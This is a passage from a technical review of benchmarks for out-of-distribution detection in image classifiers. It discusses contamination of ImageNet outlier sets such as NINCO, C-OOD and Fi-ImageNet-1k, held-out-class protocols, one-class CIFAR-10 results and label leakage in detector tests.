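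None of these controls removes every difference in how people chose and framed their photographs. Holding out some classes of a single dataset, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, comes closer. Among borrowed datasets, CIFAR-100 needs the least correction, and it is a better main test for a CIFAR-10 detector than any unchecked version of ImageNet.

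## Outlier sets for ImageNet classifiers: contamination and difficulty

A clean outlier set must exclude ten classes for a CIFAR-10 detector, but usually a thousand for an ImageNet classifier. The standard version of ImageNet, ImageNet-1k, has classes for hay, plates, poles and the seashore as well as hundreds of animals, so a photograph taken almost anywhere may show one of the classifier's classes.

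### Known objects among the outliers

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked how clean the outlier sets for ImageNet-1k were. They counted an image as an outlier only if it showed no object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 randomly chosen images from each set by eye, ignoring unclear cases. Several of the sets come from ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 21,000 classes that includes ImageNet-1k.

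| Outlier set | Contents | Images showing a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species of animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB easy | 1,000 classes far from the known ones in ImageNet's class tree | 53.4% |
| SSB hard | 1,000 classes near the known ones in that tree | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | Filtered classes from ImageNet-21k | 38.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 1,000 random classes from ImageNet-21k | 32.1% |
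| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from an earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k images that one classifier found hard | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that human labellers judged to be outliers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to classes that should not have been in the set. Places has a hayfield class, which overlaps with ImageNet-1k's hay class, and the largest group in Species is fungi, most of which would fall under ImageNet-1k's mushroom class. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. Evaluators can look for it by comparing class lists, but the lists are not always reliable. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class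 in the tree, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are a class in ImageNet-1k.

Incidental contamination occurs when a picture from an otherwise suitable class shows a known object. A picture of a table knife may include a plate, a picture of the sky may include a plane, and a picture of a "striped" texture often shows a zebra. As with Tiny ImageNet, comparing class lists won't reveal these objects. Another group had already removed four categories (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) from Textures because they matched known classes, but this only reduced the share of images showing a known object from 25.6% to 20.0%.

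Contamination can make a better classifier look like a worse detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a vision transformer with ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. For both networks, the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images is 38%. One supposed outlier shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, so its detector accepted the picture, which counted as a miss. ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, so its detector flagged the picture, which counted as a success. Another picture shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. The vision transformer predicted "orange". ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but with low enough confidence that its detector flagged the picture, which again counted as a success.

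### What contamination does to the scores

The ceiling calculated earlier for Tiny ImageNet has a general form. Suppose that a share c of the images labelled as outliers show known objects and score like ordinary inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs will then accept 95% of these images too. If the detector's miss rate on the real outliers is m and its AUROC on them is A, the test will give

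measured miss rate = (1 − c)m + 0.95c

measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + c/2

A perfect detector has a true miss rate of 0 and a true AUROC of 1, but its measured values would be much worse on the more contaminated sets:

| Outlier set | Contamination, c | Miss rate of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 0.72 |
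| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 0.90 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.99 |

Under this assumption, contamination shrinks the measured differences between detectors but doesn't change their ranking. Both formulas multiply the true value by 1 − c and add a constant, so a 10-point difference in true miss rate becomes a 4-point difference on Places. Cleaning the set should therefore improve the better detector's score more.

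Bitterwolf and colleagues found this when they compared the maximum softmax probability with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features h lie from the nearest class average:

outlier score = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. Including Σ makes the score less sensitive to directions in which ordinary images vary a lot. On a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the miss rate by 25.6 points for the softmax score and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

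The ranking of two detectors can change only if they treat the known objects differently, as in the examples of the pole and the oranges.

### Do known objects score like ordinary inputs?

Recent results contradict the assumption behind the formulas. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors each. With EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, the best detector missed 25.3% of Places images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. That is less than half the 56.5% that the formula predicts for a perfect detector. With DINOv3-7B, the figure was 17.8%.

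A detector can only do this by flagging many of the images that show known objects. Even if every image missed with EVA02-L showed known objects, the detector would have accepted at most 25.3/59.5, or 43%, of such images.

We can estimate the acceptance rate more closely, because Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on the images that passed Bitterwolf and colleagues' inspection. If the detector accepts a share r of the images with known objects, then

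measured miss rate = (1 − c)m + cr

The miss rate on the inspected images gives m, and we can solve for r.

| Outlier set | Miss rate, full set | Miss rate, inspected images | Estimated share of known-object images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% | 75% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% | 59% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% | 55% |
| SSB easy | 30.0% | 7.3% | 50% |
| SSB hard | 33.1% | 24.0% | 46% |
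| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% | 41% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% | 36% |
| 360OpenSet | 11.9% | 7.2% | 25% |
| C-OOD | 13.8% | 9.0% | 22% |

These estimates are rough because each miss rate is the best of 21 detectors, so the two figures in a row may come from different detectors, and because only 153 images from Places passed inspection. Still, none is close to 95%. The AUROC formula leads to a similar conclusion. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 94.6% on all of Places and 98.3% on the inspected part, which implies an AUROC of about 92% for known-object images against ordinary ones. That AUROC would be 50% if the detector scored the two groups alike.

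Bitterwolf and colleagues define every flag on a known object as a false alarm, because one of the classifier's thousand labels is true of the picture. This is convincing for a hayfield, which the classifier could correctly label "hay", but less convincing for the flying fox. The label "orange" would suit a photo library that tags everything in a picture, but a flag would be more useful to someone trying to identify the animal.

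The detector may also be flagging these pictures for a bad reason, such as a difference in style between Places and ImageNet. The estimates don't show whether this is so, because known-object images from ImageNet-21k should look much like ordinary ones, yet their acceptance rates range from 22% for C-OOD to 75% for IN1k-OOD. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by testing such images separately, as with the ImageNet dogs.

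### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and difficult outlier set requires someone to look at every image, because software that could do the filtering would already have solved the problem. They built such a set, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked it in three steps:

1. They chose candidate classes. Of the final 64, 35 came from Species and the rest from collections of food, household objects, scenes and other photographs.
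2. They compared each candidate with the definitions of the known classes and rejected it if it fitted any of a class's names. The Sumatran orangutan failed because one ImageNet-1k class is called "orangutan", even though the Latin name attached to that class covers only the Bornean species.
3. They looked at every image, with a vision transformer's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the known classes. They removed the image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in pictures of animal tracks.

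They did this work themselves instead of hiring labellers so they could research each doubtful case. The on-screen guesses may have introduced a small bias, because an inspector is more likely to overlook a known object that the network also failed to recognise.

With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the maximum softmax probability missed 51.9% of NINCO images and the Mahalanobis detector missed 27.5%, averaged over the 64 classes. The Mahalanobis detector's results varied widely between classes. It caught every California pitcher plant but missed 84% of donuts and 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tended to label as bagels and sea lions, respectively. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each class, so that readers can look up the kinds of outlier they expect.

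The ranking of detectors also changed. On the older, contaminated sets, the best detector for this network was ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the internal features are. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis detector came first, and its variant, relative Mahalanobis, rose from sixth to second. Contamination may not be the only cause, because NINCO also contains different classes.

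Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic images, which they call unit tests. These include plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes and several kinds of noise. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the set's 400 images. The tests are supposed to be easy, and a broken or covered camera could produce a plain black image. Yet the Mahalanobis detector missed every black, white and grey image with a pretrained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The maximum softmax probability detected all of them on the same network. ViM and both Mahalanobis detectors each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers.

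The detectors that do best on natural photographs can fail on images that look nothing like a photograph. Averaging the unit test results into the main score would hide these failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failed tests separately.

ImageNet-OOD, published by William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky in 2023, is a larger set of 31,802 images from ImageNet-21k. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, its makers also checked every image for known objects, and the set is about as hard as NINCO. With EVA02-L, the best detector missed 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% of NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues object that both sets take their outliers from outside ImageNet-1k, so a detector might still exploit differences in how the images look. This objection is stronger for NINCO, because ImageNet-OOD at least draws on the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k.

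### Difficulty chosen by a model

Removing contamination doesn't make an outlier set difficult. One way to find difficult outliers is to run a classifier on a large pool of images from classes it wasn't trained on and keep those it classifies with high confidence. ImageNet-O, built this way in 2021, contains 2,000 images selected with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1k classes.

The selected images are the mistakes of one particular network, which biases comparisons against that network. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of a pool and their mistakes are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the images that the first detector misses, the first detector's miss rate rises to 100% while the second's stays at 20%. The second detector then looks far better, although both did equally well on the whole pool. Real networks share some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

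Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, and ResNet-50 did worst. Because ResNet-50 could simply be a weak network, it is fairer to compare each classifier's scores on two outlier sets, which Rozumnyi and colleagues' figures allow. Their ResNet-50 had a best AUROC of 79.5% on ImageNet-O, about six points below its best of 85.6% on ImageNet-OOD. None of the other seven classifiers scored more than half a point lower on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-O therefore seems to be much harder than ImageNet-OOD for ResNet-50 but about equally hard for the other seven.

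Galil and colleagues' remedy is to build a separate test for each classifier from its own difficulties. Their C-OOD framework works as follows:

1. Remove from ImageNet-21k the known classes, any more general or more specific versions of them, duplicates, and classes whose objects usually appear together with a known one, such as pool tables and pool balls.
2. For each remaining class, show the classifier 150 images and average its confidence. The higher the average, the harder the class is to detect.
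3. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of difficulty, which gives eleven levels numbered from 0 to 10.
5. Test the classifier on 50 new images from each class in the chosen group.

The test images in step 5 are separate from those used to set the difficulty, so an image can't enter the test because the classifier happened to misjudge it. A developer can choose a difficulty level to suit the application. Galil and colleagues suggest that average difficulty may be enough for entertainment, while medical use may need the hardest level.

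All 525 classifiers performed worse as difficulty rose, and were near chance at level 10. Some of the hardest classes look like known ones. For example, every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a similar-looking ImageNet-1k class. The framework keeps such classes by default but lets users exclude them, since telling the two butterflies apart matters to a biologist but perhaps not to other users.

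Contamination probably accounts for some of the fall. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 38.2% of the C-OOD images, including orange trees, even though "orange" is a known class. A good classifier will be confident about an orange, so the framework will rate orange trees as very difficult outliers. Contaminated classes should therefore be concentrated at the hardest levels, where AUROC could be near chance partly because the classifier correctly recognizes known objects.

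Because the test is tailored to each classifier, level 5 consists of outliers that are of middling difficulty for that classifier, so two classifiers may be compared on different images. Galil and colleagues argue that such comparisons are still valid, but a developer who expects a particular kind of outlier would find it more useful to test every candidate on the same images.

The choice of difficulty can affect conclusions about whole families of models. Galil and colleagues report that CLIP, the image-text model, does well at low difficulty when given only the names of the known classes, with its best version beating 96% of the other models. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP used this way could not compete with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO.

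### Outliers the model has already seen

ImageNet classifiers are often pretrained on a larger dataset, which may include the classes later used as outliers. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, for example, is trained on labelled pictures of fur seals, donuts and scissors before being fine-tuned on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k. All three are outliers in NINCO because the fine-tuned classifier has no label for them, and most other NINCO classes also have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k.

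Class overlap also affects evaluations on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a suggestion that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k do well with CIFAR-100 as the outlier set partly because ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-100 share many classes.

Pretraining helps. On NINCO, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k missed 57.1% of the outliers with its best detector, while the pretrained version missed 27.5%. To test whether the gain came from familiarity with the outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k with classes that don't. They found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from better features in general, but it isn't conclusive. Even networks without pretraining performed quite differently on the two groups, so the groups are not equally difficult.

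A detector can also miss outliers from classes its network saw in pretraining. The Mahalanobis detector missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, although its network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. A classifier trained to name all the ImageNet-21k classes correctly labelled 92% of the same animals as fur seals. The pictures therefore contain enough information to separate fur seals from sea lions, but the detector's score did not reflect it.

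This comparison is difficult to repeat for models trained on huge collections from the web, because nobody has a complete list of what the pictures show. A good score from such a model is still useful to a developer whose outliers will be common things that also appear on the web. It is weaker evidence of how well the model will detect a new product or a rare disease that is entirely absent from its training data.

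### Outliers from ImageNet's own labelling errors

Instead of importing outliers from another collection, Rozumnyi and colleagues found them in the ImageNet-1k validation set, which normally supplies the in-distribution images. By one estimate they cite, about 6% of the set's labels are wrong. Many of the mislabelled images show a different ImageNet-1k class, but some show none of the classes and can therefore serve as outliers.

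They started from ReImageNet, a 2026 project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators had left 2,597 without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". For each image, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images
- the results of a reverse image search
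- the original label
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the known classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators independently checked every image and judged it to be an outlier with a specific name, an image with a known object, or ambiguous. If they agreed, their verdict stood. Otherwise, a third annotator joined them to review the image together, and they marked it ambiguous unless all three agreed.

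| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Outlier | Known object | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Forty-two percent of the images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside all thousand classes turned out to contain an object from one of those classes. Even careful annotators find it hard to keep a thousand classes in mind.

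The 655 outliers form Fi-ImageNet-1k and cover 522 concepts. More than half are closely related to the class in their original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others share only a material, shape or setting with that class, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a pattern of hexagons labelled "honeycomb".

### How detectors do on Fi-ImageNet-1k

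At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, every combination of supervised classifier and detector missed at least 64.4% of these outliers. DINOv3-7B with a version of the relative Mahalanobis detector achieved that lowest miss rate, while the lowest for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. Testing 22 more classifiers did not improve on 64.4%. The differences between this set and the others are far too large to be explained by its small size.

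The table gives EVA02-L's best results, with the detector chosen separately for each figure.

| Outlier set | Images | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| IN1k-OOD, inspected images | 235 | 35.7% | 91.3% |
| IN1k-OOD, full set | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than the full IN1k-OOD set by miss rate, which is nearly 17 points higher, but slightly easier by AUROC. Since the miss rate is measured at only one threshold, the gap in recall must close at more lenient ones.

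Contamination helps to explain why recall on IN1k-OOD doesn't rise as much. Nearly a third of its images show known objects, and no threshold can separate the ones that score like ordinary inputs from actual ordinary inputs. If all the images of known objects scored that way, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 84%. On the inspected images, EVA02-L's AUROC is 91.3%, seven points above its result on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so both measures then show the same outliers to be harder.

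Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped less on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. Both studies tested the same seven pairs of classifiers, with and without this pretraining, and it lowered the best miss rate by an average of 4.7 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 17 points on NINCO. One possible reason is that NINCO's classes overlap more with the pretraining data. Another is that better general features help less when an outlier is nearly identical to a known class.

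### Supplying the outliers' names

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight image-text models of the same type as CLIP, which need no training on ImageNet. These compare an image with written class names, so a developer can give them names of possible outliers as well. A method called NegLabel measures how much of an image's total similarity goes to the outlier names u₁, u₂ and so on, instead of the known names t₁, t₂ and so on:

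outlier score = Σₘ a(x, uₘ) / [Σₖ a(x, tₖ) + Σₘ a(x, uₘ)]

where a(x, t) = exp(similarity of x and t / 0.01). Dividing by 0.01 makes small differences in similarity count for a lot. Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.32 to "tayra", and that no other name comes close. If "tayra" is on the list of outlier names, the score is e²/(1 + e²), or 0.88. If it isn't, and the closest outlier name has a similarity of 0.25, the score is only 0.007. The method therefore depends heavily on which names the developer thinks of.

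| Outlier names supplied | Average miss rate, eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries, chosen to be far from the known names | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names that GPT-5.4 considered easy to confuse with a known class | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Both lists | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The correct names of all the outliers | 13.8% | 6.0% |

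The kind of names in a list matters more than how many there are. GPT-5.4's list did much better than WordNet's on Fi-ImageNet-1k but much worse on the iNaturalist plants, where the average miss rate was 40.4% with GPT-5.4's names and 1.2% with WordNet's.

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' features are good enough and that they lack only the right vocabulary. The result shows that the models can tell a tayra from a weasel if someone supplies both names. It also suggests that the annotators' labels are mostly right, since a model is unlikely to match so many pictures to wrong names. But supplying exactly the names that occur in the test turns detection into ordinary classification with more classes. A real system must handle outliers that nobody listed, so 6.0% is a limit for this method under ideal conditions, as Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge. Their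 choice of images may also favour the models, because an outlier that GPT-5.4 could name was easier for the annotators to confirm.

### What selecting from label errors does

Each picture in Fi-ImageNet-1k got into ImageNet because people accepted it as an example of a known class, so the set consists almost entirely of outliers that people confuse with known classes. A detector's 65% miss rate on these difficult cases doesn't estimate the share of outliers it would miss in use, where many may be far easier. The annotators also kept only pictures whose contents they could name, so the set leaves out strange or damaged images that a deployed system might well receive.

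The method improves on the alternatives by collecting outliers and ordinary images through the same process, which should remove most differences in style and resolution. Unlike ImageNet-O, it also does not select images based on the mistakes of a single classifier. All eight of the main classifiers did worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on any of the other sets, by 7 to 18 points.

Errors in the training labels may cause part of this difficulty. ImageNet-1k's training images came from similar searches and checks, so they probably also include some tayras labelled "weasel". A classifier trained on them would be more likely to give a new tayra a confident label, and a detector that measures distance from the training data would place it close to that data. Mislabelled images can also affect tests that hold out classes from a single dataset. Evaluators could measure the effect on Fi-ImageNet-1k by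 searching the training set for its 522 concepts and reporting the miss rate separately for those absent from it.

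## Making outliers by holding out classes or injecting faults

An evaluator can also make outliers without a second dataset. One way is to withhold a class from training and use its test images as outliers. For example, the evaluator can train a classifier on every CIFAR-10 class except dogs, then test it with dog images, which have the same size, format and processing as the other test images. Another way is to add faults to ordinary inputs, such as noise in a sensor reading, so that the evaluator knows when each fault began and how severe it is.

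### The argument for a single collection

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue for withholding classes. They share the usual view that a detector should flag semantic shift but ignore covariate shift, such as a change of camera or image compression. A benchmark that mixes both kinds of shift rewards a detector as much for flagging a new camera as for flagging a new kind of object, so a detector that scores well on it may do badly in practice.

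Whether a change is semantic depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier. For an object classifier, the bed still belongs to its usual class, and lower confidence due to the odd surroundings would be a sign of bias. Ahmed and Courville conclude that "out-of-distribution" means little without a stated task.

Ahmed and Courville's examples are an app that identifies species from photographs, a medical tool that may meet an unknown disease, and a self-driving car that meets a new kind of vehicle. They draw three assumptions from these examples. First, the outliers of practical interest differ in meaning from the training data. Second, they are rare, and catching them matters more than avoiding false alarms. Third, the developer has no examples of them in advance. Because of the third, Ahmed and Courville fix ODIN's settings beforehand instead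 of tuning them on each outlier set.

They built a detector with no neural network to show how easy the usual benchmarks are. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 and flags images that are unlikely under that mixture. The table gives its average precision alongside the chance level.

| Outliers | Average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% | about 50% |
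| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% | about 50% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% | about 50% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% | about 50% |
| iSUN, resized | 99.2% | about 47% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes, average of ten | 11.2% | 10% |

The cropped LSUN images are mostly patches of uniform colour, to which the mixture assigns fairly high likelihood, much as density models do to images of house numbers. Even on these images, scoring by the amount of edge in a picture gives an average precision of about 87.5%. The drop from 99% to 11% exaggerates the difference in performance because the chance levels differ, but the same detector is still nearly perfect on three borrowed datasets and close to useless on held-out classes. The smoothness score of Tack and colleagues gave similar evidence a year later.

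### Holding out each class in turn

Ahmed and Courville's protocol has four steps:

1. Remove one class from the training data and train a classifier on the rest.
2. Score the whole test set, with the removed class as the outliers.
3. Compute the average precision.
4. Repeat for every class and average the results.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the maximum softmax probability. For the last column, they also trained the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated, hoping this would make it rely more on objects' shapes.

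| Held-out class | Ordinary training | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Automobile | 14.1% | 17.4% |
| Bird | 46.6% | 51.5% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 53.1% |
| Deer | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| Dog | 25.4% | 32.1% |
| Frog | 40.9% | 52.4% |
| Horse | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| Ship | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| Truck | 27.2% | 29.2% |
| Average | 34.9% | 40.2% |

Random guessing would score 10% in every row. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on the nine classes they were trained on, but the detector was barely better than chance when the held-out class was cars, presumably because the classifiers confidently labeled many cars as trucks.

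The rotation task improved both accuracy and detection, but higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection. When Ahmed and Courville instead masked part of each training image, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3% while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They take this as a warning that a more accurate classifier can be a worse detector. The warning is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly because the fall in average precision is smaller than the variation between training runs.

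For harder tests, they chose five groups of similar ImageNet classes and held out each member in turn.

| Group | Classes | Chance | Average precision, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hound dogs | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% |

These groups resemble the species app much more closely than a test of birds against house numbers does, but they have only 50 test images per class. Ahmed and Courville inspected the candidates by hand and left out beetles because two of the classes, leaf beetle and ladybug, seemed to overlap.

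Outliers can still carry irrelevant clues when all the images come from the same collection. Ringneck snakes are small, so most photographs show them in someone's hand, and most race cars appear on a race track. A detector could flag the hand or the track instead of the animal or car. Ahmed and Courville object to benchmarks with one fixed set of held-out classes because that set might favour a method that exploits such clues. Holding out each class in turn makes the result less likely to depend on a lucky split, but it can't help if most classes have such a clue.

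They report average precision instead of AUROC because outliers are rare and AUROC doesn't account for this. McDermott and colleagues dispute that reasoning, as described earlier. A practical drawback is that average precision depends on prevalence, which here reflects the number of classes and not any application. Relative to chance, the result for dogs (2.9 times) is slightly better than the result for fungi (2.6 times), even though average precision is much lower for dogs (23.9% against 42.6%). Reporting AUROC as well would make the groups easier to compare.

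Holding out classes also takes more computation than taking outliers from another dataset. Holding out each CIFAR-10 class in turn requires training ten networks, and a developer would deploy none of them, because the deployed network would be trained on all ten classes. The average score over the ten runs therefore estimates the performance of the method rather than that of a particular finished detector.

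### Shifts that a detector should flag

Some applications need a detector to flag inputs even when the objects in them haven't changed. A covered camera sends black pictures, which is why NINCO's unit tests include them. A hospital may run a classifier on images from a scanner that its training data didn't include, and nobody knows whether it still recognises the same diseases. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the same need in robots and industrial control, where a system that detects a sensor fault can hand over to a safer controller.

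Until a classifier can handle images from the new scanner, a flag may be the only protection a patient has, even if, as Ahmed and Courville could argue, a good classifier would cope with them. To check whether the flags are warranted, a developer can collect some labelled images from the scanner and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. The flags are correct detections if accuracy collapses and false alarms if it holds up. This test needs images from the new scanner, which holding out a class can't supply.

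### One ordinary class

A popular variant reverses the proportions by training the detector on a single class and treating all the others as outliers. On CIFAR-10, for example, a detector that learns only from cats is tested on 1,000 cat images and 9,000 outliers from the other nine classes. Training needs no labels beyond the choice of the one class, so researchers use this variant to test detectors that learn without labels.

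Ahmed and Courville discourage this version because real problems with a single ordinary class usually involve small defects in one kind of object, rather than the difference between a cat and a truck. A bottle factory needs to find cracked bottles, and testing a detector with frogs as outliers gives little indication of how well it would do that.

Tack and colleagues published the full results for CSI, with an AUROC for each of the 90 combinations of ordinary class and outlier class. The average is 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Many pairs give very different results in the two directions:

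| Pair | First class ordinary | Second class ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| Deer, horse | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Truck, car | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| Airplane, car | 74.1% | 99.3% |
| Dog, horse | 76.6% | 97.4% |

The columns can differ because each uses a detector trained on a different class. They would match if difficulty depended only on how much the two classes resemble each other. Suppose one number describes each picture. Five cats have the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, three dogs have 6, 7 and 8, and the outlier score is the distance from the average of the ordinary class.

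- With cats ordinary, the average is 4. The cats score 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and the dogs score 2, 3 and 4. The AUROC is 9/15, or 0.60.
- With dogs ordinary, the average is 7. The dogs score 1, 0 and 1, and the cats score 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The AUROC is 13/15, or 0.87.

The cats may vary so much that their range includes the dogs, while the dogs vary so little that most cats fall outside theirs. Tack and colleagues remark only that the hard pairs match human intuition and don't test this explanation, but the rest of their results fit it. Detection is easiest when cars or horses are the ordinary class, with average AUROCs of 99.1% and 98.6%, and hardest when they are the outliers, with averages of 90.6% and 87.8%, as we would expect if pictures of cars and horses vary little.

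Averaging over classes hides these differences. When cats are the ordinary class, the AUROC against the other nine classes together is 86.4%, the average of nine results that range from 67.0% for dogs to 92.8% for ships. A developer whose cat detector will mostly be given dogs as outliers should expect an AUROC near 67%. The overall average of 94.3% applies to ordinary and outlier classes picked at random, a mix that no application has. Only 7 of the 90 combinations fall below 80%, so a method could improve greatly on those and barely change the average. Publishing the whole matrix, as Tack and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

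### A held-out class that was in the training data

Holding out a class works only if the class is really absent. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test in which the outlier class, memos, was not absent. The ordinary data were scanned documents from the Tobacco collection, of types such as forms and résumés. The detector measured how a language-and-layout model's internal features changed when parts of the model were switched off, and compared those changes with the ones seen on ordinary training documents. Its AUROC was 0.326.

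An AUROC that far below 0.5 can have several causes. In this case, the model had learned to recognise memos, and the documents used to fit the detector included the training memos. The detector was therefore right to treat memos as ordinary, but the test counted each of these correct decisions as an error.

By itself, this explains an AUROC near 0.5, but not one far below it. For any two classes, the share of pairs in which the first scores higher and the share in which the second does must add up to 1. So if a detector is fitted to ten classes of equal size and each is treated in turn as the supposed outlier, the ten AUROCs must average exactly 0.5. Classes near the centre of the data, evidently including memos, fall below that average, and classes at the edge rise above it. Balachandran later leaked five CIFAR-10 classes on purpose. With a ResNet-50 and a Mahalanobis detector, the AUROCs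 ranged from 0.25 for cars to 0.73 for cats and averaged 0.48.

Balachandran corrected the test by deleting the memos and retraining the model with five random seeds:

| Memos | Original detector | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Removed, models retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

Using advertisements, a class the model had never learned, as the outliers gave a score of 0.936 without retraining. The correction also showed that the original detector was no better than the much simpler Mahalanobis distance, which the leak had obscured.

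The last column of the table can help find such leaks. It gives the AUROC of a simple linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups. The classifier needs labelled outliers, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows whether the model's features separate the groups. A model trained to recognise memos has features that separate them perfectly. Balachandran therefore suspects a leak if the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 while the best unsupervised detector stays below 0.65. A new class that is merely difficult should have a lower supervised score too. In a test with newsgroup posts, a held-out topic on Mac hardware scored at most 0.60 with the unsupervised detectors but only 0.88 with the supervised classifier, so the rule correctly did not flag a leak.

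To check the rule, Balachandran built 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean tests from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rule caught 18 of the leaks and wrongly flagged one clean test, which used CIFAR-100 as ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as outliers. Both missed leaks involved cats. These figures overstate how well the rule works, for three reasons. First, the 52 tests share only four trained networks. Second, judging by the published averages, the supervised condition changed none of the 52 verdicts because nearly every test met it, so the verdicts depended only on whether the unsupervised score was low. Third, when Balachandran applied the same rule to the ordinary output features of the document model, it caught the original memo leak with only two of five random seeds.

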